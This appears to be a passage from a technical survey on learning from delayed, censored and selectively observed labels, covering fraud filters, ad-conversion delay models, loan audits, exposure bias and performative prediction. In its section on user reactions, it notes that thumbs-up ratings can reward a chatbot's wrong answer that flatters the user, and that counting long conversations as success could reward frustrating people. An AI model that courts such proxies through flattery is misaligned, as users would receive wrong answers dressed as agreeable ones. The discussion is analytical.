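The classifiers' predictions on arriving examples got worse with longer delays. The only consistent exception was a classifier that uses recent labels as an input, which improved slightly at the shortest delay and then declined. There was no clear difference between sudden and gradual shifts. The sum above may explain this, since Awad and Sengar used the same delays for both.

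### Revising predictions while they wait

While a payment waits for its label, labels for earlier payments arrive and train the filter, which can then score the waiting payment again. Grzenda, Gomes and Bifet proposed this *continuous re-evaluation* in 2020. Awad and Sengar predicted all waiting examples again after every 100 new labels and compared each example's last revised prediction with its original one.

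Revision improved every resampling method on every synthetic stream. At the longest delay, the average gain in G-mean ranged from 0.10 to 0.14. The revised scores were almost the same at all three delays, about 0.66 for an ordinary random forest and 0.80 for the best method.

A fixed delay makes this result almost inevitable. Just before the label of payment i arrives, the filter has trained on the labels of all earlier payments except at most the last 100. Without a delay, it would have trained on the same payments by the time it first scored payment i. Revision therefore gives the bank the prediction it would have had without the delay, but only when the true label is about to arrive. Earlier revisions use fewer new labels but leave more time to act. They are useful for decisions the bank can reverse, such as leaving an account open, but not for money that has already gone.

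Results on six real streams were more mixed. The speed of their shifts was unknown, so Awad and Sengar set the delay to 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of each stream's length. On a forest-cover stream, several classifiers lost more than half of their G-mean at the longest delay. Revision recovered a good part of the loss on this stream, raising G-mean by more than 0.15 for several classifiers and by 0.247 for one at the middle delay. On a stream of credit applications with no detected shifts, the delay barely lowered G-mean, and revision changed it by less than 0.01 in either direction.

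The number of shifts in a stream poorly predicted how much delayed labels lowered scores. A shift detector found 74 shifts in a stream of insect recordings, but scores hardly changed with the delay. It found 76 in an electricity stream, where scores dropped sharply at the shortest delay, about 45 examples. Revision recovered only 0.005 to 0.025 for most classifiers on that stream. Electricity demand follows a cycle of 48 readings, so the most recent labels are especially informative, and revising after every 100 labels was probably too infrequent to make use of them.

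Recommendations based on the synthetic streams also failed on the real ones. Awad and Sengar looked for methods whose score no other method matched with fewer additional training examples. UOB, a resampling method, had the best score at every delay on the synthetic streams, but it met this criterion on only one real stream, the card-fraud data, where its G-mean was 0.902 against 0.897 for a simple classifier without resampling. Adding artificial examples to a nearest-neighbour classifier raised its score by about 0.17 on the synthetic streams, but this method did not meet the criterion on any real stream. On the electricity and network-intrusion streams, only classifiers without resampling met it.

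Each synthetic stream had one shift, at a known time. The real streams had between 0 and 76 detected shifts, and their rare classes varied in how easily a classifier could recognise them. Awad and Sengar recommend choosing a method based on the stream's recent labelled data and reconsidering the choice regularly.

All the delays on real streams were far shorter than a bank's. One percent of the card-fraud stream is 2,848 payments, which a bank with a million payments a day receives in about four minutes.

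### Why alarms based on errors sound late

Common drift detectors such as DDM and ADWIN raise an alarm when a model's error rate rises. They can count errors only on payments whose labels have arrived. If labels arrive d payments late and fraudsters change tactics at payment T, the detector gets its first evidence at payment T + d and raises an alarm at T + d + n, where n is the number of labels needed to recognise the change.

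Suppose the filter used to catch 60% of frauds and now catches 30%. Among 50 confirmed frauds, the expected number of misses rises from 20 to 35, an increase of more than four standard deviations, which is unlikely to be due to chance. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, 50 frauds occur in about 25,000 payments, or 36 minutes at a million payments a day. If the labels take 30 days to arrive, waiting for them accounts for nearly all the delay before the alarm. When the alarm sounds, the bank has only those 50 examples of the new tactic for retraining.

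When label delays vary randomly, some labels can arrive early because a few cardholders complain right away. But these early labels may differ from the later ones. According to *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022), a long delay can also leave detectors without enough recent labels.

A rise in the error rate can also trigger an alarm when the filter is no worse than before. For example, a filter that misses 40% of frauds and flags 0.1% of legitimate payments has an overall error rate of 0.18% when 0.2% of payments are fraudulent. If the fraud rate doubles to 0.4%, the error rate rises to 0.26%, although the filter handles each class as before. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework* proposes monitoring the two classes separately. In its tests, a detector of this kind raised no excess false alarms when only the class frequencies changed, unlike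 detectors that used the overall error rate.

The same framework counts each payment that is still waiting for its label according to the model's calibrated class probabilities, then replaces this estimate when the true label arrives. On real data this improved the estimate of recall in some settings, but corrected precision and F1 only partly. The calibration uses labels that have already arrived, so it is out of date too.

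### Following clusters when labels never come

If no labels arrive after the start, a learner can try to track each class as its inputs shift. This is a form of gradual self-training that carries labels forward through groups of inputs more than through individual predictions.

Dyer, Capo and Polikar introduced COMPOSE, an early method of this kind, in 2013. It works on one batch of inputs at a time:

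1. Starting from the labelled examples, it spreads their labels to nearby unlabelled inputs in the batch.
2. It draws a boundary around each class and shrinks it, keeping only the inputs in the core.
3. It uses these core inputs as the labelled examples for the next batch.

The core of a class is the part most likely to overlap with the same class in the next batch, while inputs near its edge are more likely to have the wrong label.

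SCARGC, which Souza, Silva and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Data stream classification guided by clustering on nonstationary environments*, tracks cluster centres instead. It first divides the labelled data into clusters and records the class of each. Once it has collected enough new inputs, it clusters them, starting from the old centres, and gives each new cluster the label of the nearest old one. It then trains a new classifier on the newly labelled inputs.

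The earlier example of two classes centred at −1 and +1 shows when this works. If both classes move by +0.5, the new centres are −0.5 and +1.5. Each is still closest to the old centre of its own class, so the labels are right. If both classes move by +1.5 at once, the new centres are +0.5 and +2.5. Both are closest to the old centre at +1, so the lower class gets the wrong label. In this example, the method can handle any move smaller than 1, which is half the distance between the centres.

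The clusters of two classes can also merge for a while and then separate, after which their positions no longer show which is which. And if a cluster stays in place while its label changes, as in the gift-card scam, there is no movement to track.

Researchers have mostly tested such methods on streams that suit them. Souza and colleagues published a benchmark of gradual and incremental shifts for testing them. The method in *AiGAS-dEVL* (2026) represents each class by a network of typical points that grows and moves with the data. On synthetic data sets, it reduced error by an average of 39.5% compared with baseline methods, but Awad and Sengar's results are a reason not to expect the same gain on real streams.

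### Combining late labels with recent inputs

When labels do arrive eventually, a learner can use them for lasting changes and use pseudo-labels only to bridge the delay. Wang and You (2026), in *DT-GOL*, divide these jobs between a lasting learner and a temporary branch. For each new payment, the method

1. updates the lasting learner on the true label that has just arrived, for payment t − d;
2. copies the lasting learner and takes one training step on pseudo-labels for the payments still waiting;
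3. predicts payment t with a fixed weighted average of the lasting learner and the copy;
4. discards the copy.

As with a test-time adaptation method that resets after every input, errors in the pseudo-labels cannot build up from one payment to the next.

To generate pseudo-labels, DT-GOL links each recent input to its nearest neighbour in a denser region and passes labels along these links, first towards the dense centres and then outwards. Each pseudo-label is a probability that combines the classifier's prediction, the typical prediction for that class and the labels of neighbouring inputs, with more weight on whichever is most certain. Like other forms of self-training, the method therefore assumes that inputs in the same cluster share a label.

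DT-GOL had the lowest or joint lowest error on nine of ten real data sets. Its average error was 27.5%, compared with about 29% for OVFM, the strongest earlier method in the test. OVFM models the inputs' distribution but was not designed for late labels. IWMS, a method from a label-delay study on image streams, had a higher error than FOBOS on seven of the ten data sets. FOBOS is a classical online learner that waits for the true labels.

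Removing pseudo-labels from DT-GOL lowered its average accuracy on the ten data sets by 2.3 percentage points. Replacing its lasting learner and temporary branch with a single learner trained on both kinds of label lowered it by 3.8 points, so in this test mixing pseudo-labels with true labels was worse than not using pseudo-labels at all.

Wang and You also measured accuracy between the start of a shift and the arrival of the first labels from it, a period they call the blind adaptation zone. On a synthetic stream, DT-GOL's average accuracy in this period was 63.9%, almost the same as OVFM's. But its accuracy fell at most 12.7 percentage points below its level before the shift, compared with 21.3 for OVFM. The pseudo-labels seem to have reduced the largest drop without raising the average.

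Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Region Enhanced Online Learning Method for Intermediate Verification Latency*, try to identify which old labels are still valid by looking for regions of the input space that the shift has not affected, and they use these stable regions in training. Their measure of change needs only unlabelled inputs, so a region could appear stable while a concept shift makes its old labels misleading.

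### Quick and late labels in fraud detection

Banks get some fraud labels quickly, because analysts investigate a small number of alerts and report whether each was fraud. Labels for the great majority of payments arrive later, after customers have had time to complain. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) concluded that a fraud-detection system should handle the two kinds of label separately.

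"Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information" compares several ways of learning from analysts' feedback and delayed labels, using either an ensemble of models or a sliding window of recent data. The best strategy trained one classifier on the feedback and another on the delayed labels, then combined their outputs. On a large set of real card transactions, this substantially increased the share of alerts that were fraud, which matters most to investigators because they can check only a few of them.

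If analysts check 500 payments a day and the bank eventually labels a million, the analysts' feedback makes up only 0.05% of the labels. A single classifier trained on all the labels would barely respond to the feedback, although it provides the only labels from the past few days. The feedback also comes from payments that the filter flagged, so fraud is far more common in it than among payments as a whole, and mixing the two groups would blur that difference.

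Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues later proposed a learning strategy in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017) that addresses rare fraud, changing tactics and late labels together. They used more than 75 million transactions made over three years to study the effects of rare fraud and changing tactics.

Quick feedback shortens the delay only for fraud that the filter already flags, because analysts see only the payments it flags. Analysts may catch within a day that a stolen card is being used to buy electronics, but the bank still has to wait for disputes to learn about the gift-card scam.

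## Learning from outcomes that may still happen

A bank learns that a payment was fraudulent when the cardholder disputes it, but it never receives confirmation that a payment was legitimate. It has to infer this from the absence of a dispute, and the cardholder may not have noticed last week's payment yet. Online advertising has the same problem, and much of the research on it comes from that field.

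### Censored clicks

Advertising platforms predict the probability that a click on an ad will lead to a purchase, and use it to choose which ads to show and how much to bid for them. A purchase counts as a result of the click if it happens within a set window. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google's advertisers choose windows from two hours to 90 days.

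The click gets a positive label as soon as the user buys something. If there has been no purchase, the user may still buy something before the window closes or may never buy anything, and *Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed Binary Feedback* (2022) points out that these two cases look the same. Such a click is *censored*, a term statisticians also use for patients who are still alive when a medical study ends. The click's age provides some information, since a user who has bought nothing 20 days after a click is much less likely to buy than one who clicked an hour ago.

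Platforms must therefore choose between labeling every recent click without a purchase as negative, which gives them fresh data with many wrong labels, and waiting for a 30-day window to close, which gives them correct labels that are a month old. For a campaign whose audience changes over a week, waiting means a delay-to-drift ratio of more than 4. Much shorter delays can also hurt. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Tejani and colleagues, 2019) found that delaying updates to Twitter's ad models by even five minutes could do serious damage.

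### The delay identity

Let D be the time from click to purchase, or infinity if the user never buys. Let v be the full window, such as 30 days, and o a shorter age, such as one day. Anyone who buys within o has also bought within v, so

P(D ≤ o | x) = P(D ≤ v | x) × P(D ≤ o | D ≤ v, x)

The purchase rate observed by age o is the eventual purchase rate, p(x), times the share of eventual purchases that arrive by age o, F(o | x).

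Suppose 10% of clicks eventually lead to a purchase and 40% of those purchases happen within a day of the click. After one day, the platform sees a purchase rate of 4%. It can divide this by 0.40 to recover the 10% without waiting a month.

If buyers start taking longer to decide, and only 25% of purchases arrive in the first day, the platform records a first-day purchase for 2.5% of clicks even though demand has not changed. Dividing by the old share, 40%, gives an estimated purchase rate of 6.25%, so demand seems to have fallen by more than a third. If a purchase is worth €50 to the advertiser, the platform will value each click at about €3.13 instead of €5 and will lose auctions that it should win. If buyers speed up, the platform will overbid.

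The correction therefore assumes that the delay distribution is stable. This can't be checked from first-day purchases alone, because a first-day rate of 2.5% could result from either slower buyers or weaker demand. The share of purchases assumed to arrive on the first day also has to match the kind of click. If two products both have an eventual rate of 10%, but 80% of one product's purchases and 20% of the other's arrive on the first day, using a common share of 50% gives estimates of 16% and 4%.

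A bank that estimates fraud from the disputes filed in the first 30 days relies on the same assumption. Suppose 70% of disputes usually arrive by then, but only 35% of disputes about small gift-card purchases do, because cardholders tend to overlook those purchases. If the true gift-card fraud rate is 1%, the bank will see 0.35% after 30 days. Dividing by the usual 70% gives an estimate of 0.5%, half the true rate.

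### Modelling the delay

Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, trained two models together. One predicts the eventual purchase probability p(x), and the other predicts how quickly eventual buyers buy, assuming that their delays follow an exponential distribution with rate λ(x). Training maximises the likelihood of what the platform has observed so far:

- For a click that led to a purchase after d days, the likelihood is p(x) λ(x) exp(−λ(x) d).
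- For a click of age e without a purchase, it is 1 − p(x) + p(x) exp(−λ(x) e).

The likelihood of a click without a purchase is the probability that the user will never buy plus the probability that the user will buy but has not done so yet. For a new click, the sum is 1 whatever p(x) is, so the click has no effect on training. As the click ages, the sum approaches 1 − p(x), the usual likelihood of a negative example. If 10% of clicks eventually lead to a purchase and 40% of those purchases happen in the first day, a user who has not bought after two days still has a 3.8% chance of buying, which falls to 0.3% after a week. After training, the platform needs only the model of p(x).

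The exponential distribution is a convenient simplification. Badanidiyuru and colleagues observe that delays have long tails, differ between advertisers and often fit no standard distribution. Later researchers tried other distributions or estimated the shape from the data.

Training only on recent clicks creates another problem. When λ(x)e is small, the probability of having seen a purchase is

p(x) [1 − exp(−λ(x) e)] ≈ p(x) λ(x) e

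When all the clicks are recent, the data determine the product of the purchase rate p(x) and the speed of purchase λ(x), but neither factor. A 10% purchase rate therefore fits about as well as a 5% rate with buyers who purchase twice as fast. Badanidiyuru and colleagues describe this ambiguity in an extension of Chapelle's model to clicks that lead to several purchases. Older clicks in each batch of training data usually resolve it, but a model that trains continuously on the newest clicks no longer receives them.

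### Counting every click as a negative

Ktena and colleagues wanted to avoid using the delay model or storing examples while waiting for labels. They predicted clicks on video ads, which can come a minute, an hour or a day after the ad appears, but their method applies equally to purchases. Every example enters training immediately as a negative. If the user later responds, the same example enters again as a positive.

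Of 1,000 clicks with a purchase rate of 10%, the training stream eventually contains 1,000 negatives and 100 positives. A model trained on this stream learns a rate of 100/1,100, or 9.1%. In general it learns

b(x) = p(x) / [1 + p(x)], so p(x) = b(x) / [1 − b(x)]

One correction is to apply this formula to the model's output, which turns 9.1% back into 10%. Another is to give each example an importance weight, which is the true probability of its label divided by that label's probability in the stream. The weight is 1 + p(x) for positives and [1 − p(x)] [1 + p(x)] for negatives. Here the 100 positives count as 110 and the 1,000 negatives as 990, so positives make up 10% of the total.

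The weights depend on p(x), which the model is still learning, so Ktena and colleagues used the model's current prediction instead. They proved that the gradient still moves the prediction towards the true rate. Unlike in self-training, a wrong prediction does not reinforce itself, because the number of real purchases determines the value that training converges to.

The formulas assume that all eventual purchases have entered the stream. For a campaign that started yesterday, the stream may contain 1,000 negatives and only 40 positives, so the corrected estimate is just the first-day rate of 4%. In an older campaign, late purchases from earlier clicks make up for those still to come from new clicks, but only while traffic is steady. If the daily number of clicks doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, the first day brings 2,000 negatives, 80 purchases from new clicks and 60 from older ones, which gives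 an estimate of 7%.

In a live test at Twitter, this approach earned 55% more revenue per thousand ad requests than training on the same kind of stream without a correction. In offline tests, Chapelle's approach did best with a linear model on public purchase data, but with a neural network on Twitter's data it did worse than all three alternatives that Ktena and colleagues proposed.

### Waiting for a while

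A platform can reduce the number of false negatives by waiting briefly before it labels a click. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling*, combined a short waiting window with importance weights. Each click gets its first label at the end of the window, and purchases that come later enter the stream again as positives. Let r(x) = p(x) [1 − F(o | x)] be the probability of a purchase after the window. The weights are then

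- 1 + r(x) for positives
- [1 − p(x)] [1 + r(x)] / [1 − p(x) + r(x)] for negatives

With a one-day window in the running example, r is 6%. From 1,000 clicks, the stream eventually receives 960 negatives and 100 positives. After weighting, they count as 954 and 106, so positives make up 10% of the weighted total. Without a waiting window, r equals p and the weights match those of Ktena and colleagues.

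Computing r requires estimating the share of late purchases, usually with a model trained on older logs, so the method again assumes that delays are stable. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (2020) also uses importance weights, an idea from covariate-shift correction. *DMRL* (2026) describes DelayAdapter, which instead treats recent clicks as unlabelled data and uses older clicks with reliable labels to adapt a model to the recent ones.

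Another option is to split the full window into several shorter ones and train a separate model for each. The model for first-day purchases can learn from yesterday's clicks, while the model for purchases between days 8 and 30 has to use clicks at least 30 days old. No model trains on an incomplete label. Gao and Yang (2022), in *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling*, took this approach, and Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *MTL-MHOL*, extended it. In their version, each model estimates h_b, the probability of a purchase in window b if there has been none before, and the overall probability is

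p(x) = 1 − (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_B)

Splitting rare purchases among several models leaves each with few positive examples, so Tejera Vicente and colleagues also train the shared part of the network to predict a more common signal of user engagement. Their method matched the 2020 importance-weighting approach.

Using separate windows means assuming that the later purchase rates are stable, rather than the share. Suppose that 4% of clicks lead to a purchase on the first day, 4% on days 2 to 7 and 2% on days 8 to 30. The table shows what each assumption implies one day after a change, when only the first-day rate is up to date.

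| Change | True eventual rate | First-day rate | Estimate from the old share | Estimate from the old later rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Buyers slow down | 10% | 2.5% | 6.25% | 8.5% |
| Demand halves | 5% | 2% | 5% | 8% |

The old share gives the right answer when demand halves, but the old later rates give a closer estimate when buyers slow down. Badanidiyuru and colleagues reduce the problem by adding the number of purchases so far as an input to each model for later purchases. They found that purchase counts in different windows were highly correlated, so with this input, few purchases on the first day lower the forecast for the rest of the month. They recommend using between 3 and 10 windows, because training with more windows takes more computation.

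### Learning the delay from late purchases

Late purchases show how long buyers take, and they arrive every day. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, used this evidence in a system for the video company Kuaishou, which updates its advertising model every hour. The system trains on two streams:

- *Clicks.* Each click enters once, an hour after it happened, with a label for whether the user has bought anything yet. The system multiplies the predicted 30-day purchase probability by the estimated share of purchases in the first hour, and trains the product to match this label. Only the purchase model changes.
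- *Purchases.* Each purchase enters when it happens, together with the time since the click. Only the delay model changes.

Purchases that arrive today come from clicks on many different days, so the purchase stream needs a correction. Suppose half of all purchases come on the day of the click and half a week later. If 1,000 clicks a week ago and 3,000 today each have a 10% purchase rate, today's arrivals are 150 immediate purchases and 50 from week-old clicks. A simple count would overestimate the share of immediate purchases at 75%. TWICE compares each count with all the purchases expected from the clicks that produced it (150 out of 300 and 50 out of 100) and recovers the even split.

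More precisely, TWICE divides the 30 days into 12 intervals. Let q_k be the share of purchases with a delay in interval k, Δ_k the length of that interval, and R_k the total predicted purchase probability of the past clicks that would now be in it. The probability that a newly arrived purchase has a delay in interval k is

Q(k) = (R_k q_k / Δ_k) / Σ_j (R_j q_j / Δ_j)

The system fits the shares q_k by maximising this probability for the observed delays. It estimates them separately for groups of similar clicks, using ten stable features such as purchase type and device.

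Li and colleagues assume that the predicted purchase probabilities are right on average within each group and period, and that the delay distribution within a group stays the same over the 30 days. A sudden change violates one of these assumptions. If demand halves today, the old predictions for today's clicks are too high, and the delay model attributes the shortage of quick purchases to slower buying. It can distinguish lower demand from slower buying only as the later purchases arrive or fail to arrive.

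Li and colleagues tested the method on 15.6 million clicks in public data from the advertising company Criteo and on 174 million clicks from an industrial advertising system. They measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a random click that led to a purchase a higher score than a random click that did not. In the table, 0% is the AUC of a model trained only on one-hour labels, and 100% is the AUC of a model that receives complete 30-day labels without delay. MISS combines models with different waiting windows. The influence-function method, from Ding, Wu and colleagues' *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions*, adjusts the model's parameters directly when a late purchase reverses a label.

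| Method | Criteo | Industrial data |
|---|---|---|
| Chapelle's delay model | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Importance weights (2020) | 33.9% | 25.3% |
| Waiting window with weights | 43.8% | 36.0% |
| Influence functions | 55.8% | 50.7% |
| MISS | 57.2% | 56.0% |
| TWICE | 81.8% | 72.7% |

The percentages describe a narrow range, since complete labels raised the AUC on Criteo only from 0.8353 to 0.8426. TWICE's advantage over MISS came mostly from slow buyers, growing from 0.0001 for purchases within an hour to 0.004 for those after two weeks. Keeping the streams separate also mattered, because the AUC on Criteo fell from 0.8413 to 0.8395, about the level of MISS, when late purchases updated the purchase model as well.

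In an eight-day live test on 10% of traffic, TWICE raised revenue by 1.858% and purchases by 2.061% compared with the existing model, which already used importance weights. The ratio of predicted to actual purchases rose from 0.961 to 0.990. Li and colleagues counted outcomes only after all the 30-day windows had closed, so the results are not affected by the delay that TWICE is meant to correct. Kuaishou then used TWICE for all its traffic. The test was short and may not have included a sharp change in buying delays, so the gain is only weak evidence that the system would handle one well.

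### Purchases that customers return or repeat

Customers sometimes return what they bought, so a positive label can also be temporary. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a data set from the shopping app Taobao with 41.0 million clicks, 3.7 million purchases and 2.0 million refunds. The refund rate is higher than usual because the researchers deliberately included more users who often return goods.

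Late purchases make the observed net purchase rate too low, while late refunds make it too high. Suppose 10% of clicks lead to a purchase and 20% of purchases to a refund, so the true net rate is 8%. If all the purchases but only a quarter of the refunds have arrived, the observed rate is 9.5%. Correcting the rate requires applying the delay identity once for purchases and once for refunds.

Luo and colleagues therefore predict the purchase rate and the refund rate separately and multiply the purchase rate by one minus the refund rate. In a comparison using a simple online method, this approach overestimated net purchases by 4%, while predicting them directly overestimated them by 24%. Their full method also gives each stage its own waiting window and importance weights. Among purchase windows from 4 minutes to 6 hours, about 70 minutes worked best. For refunds, windows longer than about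 15 minutes made the predictions worse.

Luo and colleagues also measured the benefit of fresh labels. A model updated daily using only complete labels reached an AUC of 0.7476 for net purchases. A simple method that trained continuously on incomplete labels reached 0.7525, and the full method reached 0.7588. The simple method had almost no advantage over the daily model on log loss, which also penalises inaccurate probabilities (0.1801 against 0.1805). Fresh but incomplete labels helped it rank clicks more than they helped it estimate the probabilities that bids depend on.

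A similar trade-off appears when the label is an amount of money. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction*, studied the total that a Taobao customer spends within seven days of a click. Of the 7.16 million clicks in their data that led to a purchase, 54% led to more than one. About 40% of the final amount came from immediate purchases, and just over 60% had arrived within a day. A model trained continuously on the amounts so far had a higher AUC than one updated daily on complete totals (0.8165 against 0.8055), but its predictions were within 20% of the true total for fewer clicks (24.95% against 25.56%).

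They estimate the missing part of each total with a separate network. It predicts the gap between the logarithm of the amount so far and that of the final amount, based on the click's features, the time elapsed and the number of purchases. After the seven days, the main model trains again on the true total. Together with separate branches for single and repeat buyers, this raised the AUC to 0.8235 and the share of predictions within 20% of the true amount to 26.12%, so nearly three quarters were still off by more than that. The platform multiplies the predicted amounts into its bids, which affect which ads users see and which clicks the next model can learn from.

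## Labels that the model's own decisions shape

An advertising platform learns only from clicks on ads that its earlier models selected. The same problem affects video sites that record what users watch, coding tools that record which suggestions programmers accept, and chatbots that collect ratings. These labels are free and number in the millions, but the model that learns from them has already influenced them.

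### What reactions measure

Designers use each reaction as a substitute for something they cannot observe.

| Reaction | What it records | What the designers want to know | A case where the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | The title or picture attracted the user | Whether the item was worth opening | A misleading headline |
| Watch time | How long the video played | Whether the viewer valued it | A video left running in an empty room |
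| Accepted code suggestion | The programmer pressed a key | Whether the code is correct and useful | Code that the programmer deletes an hour later |
| Thumbs-up | Someone who chose to vote liked the answer | Whether the answer is correct and helpful | A wrong answer that flatters the user |

A missing reaction is harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a user may be satisfied with a chatbot's answer and still not copy it, so this kind of feedback contains no certain negatives. Developers often use an arbitrary rule to decide what a missing reaction means. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a modified version of Continue, an open-source plugin for code editors, which reports a suggestion as rejected if the programmer does not press Tab within ten seconds. The plugin therefore reports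 a rejection even if the programmer accepts the code after checking it for 15 seconds.

Longer conversations can be a sign of frustration rather than satisfaction. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) measured the sentiment of developers' messages to a coding assistant. Conversations with negative sentiment lasted about 10 turns, compared with about 6 for positive and 4 for neutral ones. A company that treated long conversations as a sign of success could reward its model for frustrating people.

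### The loans a lender never makes

A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing, financial auditing and content moderation.

Suppose a lender earns €500 on each loan that a customer repays and loses €4,500 on each default. It breaks even at a default rate of 10%, so it rejects everyone whose predicted rate is higher. Of 10,000 applicants, 8,000 are employees, whose predicted and true default rates are both 4%. The other 2,000 are self-employed. In the model's training data, 20% of such borrowers defaulted, so the lender rejects them all. Their true rate has since fallen to 8%, so lending to them would earn €200,000.

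The lender's records show 320 defaults on 8,000 loans, exactly as predicted. Retraining on these loans cannot correct the 20% estimate for self-employed applicants, because none of them received a loan. If the employees' default rate had risen to 20%, the lender would have learned of it from its losses. Because the lender never finds out which refused applicants would have repaid, its overestimates of risk last longer than its underestimates.

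A fraud filter can also cut off its own supply of labels. If a bank retrains the filter to block small gift-card purchases, cardholders have no such charges to dispute, so the bank cannot tell from disputes when the scam has ended.

### Random audits and inverse-probability weights

The lender can *audit* its rejections by granting loans to a random 5% of the applicants it would otherwise reject. Here that means 100 loans to self-employed people, about 8 of which will default. The model predicted 20 defaults, and the difference of three standard deviations is too large to attribute to chance.

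To evaluate or retrain the model on these loans, the lender has to correct for how rarely it grants them. Let π_i be the probability that the lender observes the outcome for applicant i, which is 1 for employees and 0.05 for the self-employed. *Inverse-probability weighting* estimates the average loss over all N applicants as

(1/N) Σ ℓ_i / π_i

where the sum runs over the applicants with an observed outcome. An applicant enters the sum with probability π_i and then counts 1/π_i times, so each contributes the right amount on average. In the example, every audited loan counts 20 times. The estimated default rate is (320 + 8 × 20) / 10,000 = 4.8%, which is correct, whereas a simple count gives 328 / 8,100 = 4.0%. The method resembles the re-weighting for covariate shift, but this lender sets the probabilities itself and does not have to estimate them.

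The audits cost money whenever the model is right. If 20% of the self-employed still defaulted, the 100 loans would lose the lender €50,000. The audits are also imprecise. With 100 loans, the standard error of the 8% estimate is 2.7 percentage points, which is small enough to rule out a 20% default rate but too large to show that the rate is below the break-even point of 10%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 740 loans, more than a third of the self-employed applicants. The large weights also add noise to any estimate for the whole population, making the 8,100 loans about as informative as 2,100 unweighted ones.

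Without any audits, the lender cannot check a correction for the rejected group, as *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* observes. Past decisions can sometimes substitute for audits if they varied. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for selection bias often fail on selective labels, even when the data include every factor behind the decisions. One obstacle in the example is the fixed cut-off, which makes π_i zero for every self-employed applicant and the weight infinite.

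One proposed method uses cases on which experts agree. As *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes it, a case that several experts consistently reject gets a negative label. If the experts share an outdated belief about the self-employed, that belief enters the training data. The 2023 paper instead uses the differences between decision-makers. Suppose a strict and a lenient loan officer each receive 1,000 randomly assigned applicants. The strict officer approves 800, of whom 32 default, and the lenient one approves 900, of whom 44 default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, the extra 100 borrowers account for 12 defaults, a rate of 12%. The comparison gives no information about people whom every officer rejects.

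Lenders also use *reject inference*, which fills in the missing outcomes with estimates from a model trained on the accepted cases. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) uses such estimates and makes clear that some assumption about the unseen cases is unavoidable. These estimates are pseudo-labels, and for the self-employed they would repeat the 20%.

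An organisation can also choose its audits deliberately. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) studies an algorithm that selects some job applicants for interview partly for what the firm will learn from them. Its evaluation also had the problem of selective labels, because the firm's records held no interview outcomes for candidates whom the algorithm would have selected but the firm had not.

In medicine, random audits may be unacceptable. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies the prediction of neurological recovery, where the treatment decision determines whether doctors observe the outcome. Inverse-probability weighting requires that the recorded data account for who received which treatment, and it still cannot supply the true outcome for a patient whose recovery nobody observed. The paper uses experts' judgements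 of what would have happened, which requires manual labelling again.

### Users click only on what they see

A recommender system has a milder form of the same problem, called *exposure bias*, because users see a few items out of millions and mostly look at the top of the list. Suppose 80% of users notice the video in the first slot and 20% notice the one in the fifth. Of those who notice, 10% click on the first video and 15% on the fifth, so the platform records click rates of 8% and 3%. A model trained on these rates keeps the weaker video on top, where it gets more clicks that seem to justify its position.

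Dividing each click rate by the probability that users noticed the item, which is again inverse-probability weighting, recovers the 10% and 15%. The platform does not record which items users noticed, but it can estimate the probability for each slot by swapping items between slots at random in a small share of visits. If the first video's click rate falls from 8% to 2% in the fifth slot, users notice the fifth slot a quarter as often as the first. Users in the experiment get slightly worse lists. An item that the platform never shows has a probability of zero, and as with the rejected borrowers, no weight can help until the platform shows it to somebody. Waiting does not help either, although it does with late purchases.

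Users are also more likely to react to some kinds of chatbot answers than others. Suppose 60% of a model's coding answers are good and users copy half of the good ones, while 90% of its factual answers are good and users copy 5% of those. The copy rates are 30% and 4.5%, so a system that rewards copying would favour the coding answers, even though they are worse on average. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* argues that existing corrections do not fit this case, because methods for data without negative examples often assume that the observed positives are unbiased, and methods that remove the bias need explicit labels.

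### Predictions that change the outcome

A model can change outcomes as well as affect which ones the lender or platform observes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower more interest because its model predicts a high risk of default. The higher payments then make default more likely.

Suppose 5% of borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point. For a predicted rate p, the actual default rate is

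m(p) = 5% + 0.5 p

If the bank starts by predicting 5%, it observes 7.5%. It retrains the model to predict 7.5% and observes 8.75%. Retraining again gives 9.4%, and repeating the process brings the rate closer and closer to 10%. At 10% the prediction matches the outcome, so retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*. If each point of predicted risk added 1.2 points instead, every rise would be larger than the last and the predictions would never settle.

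The general version replaces the fixed data distribution with D(θ), the distribution that results from using a model with parameters θ. Repeated retraining follows the rule

θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{z ~ D(θ_t)} ℓ(z; θ)

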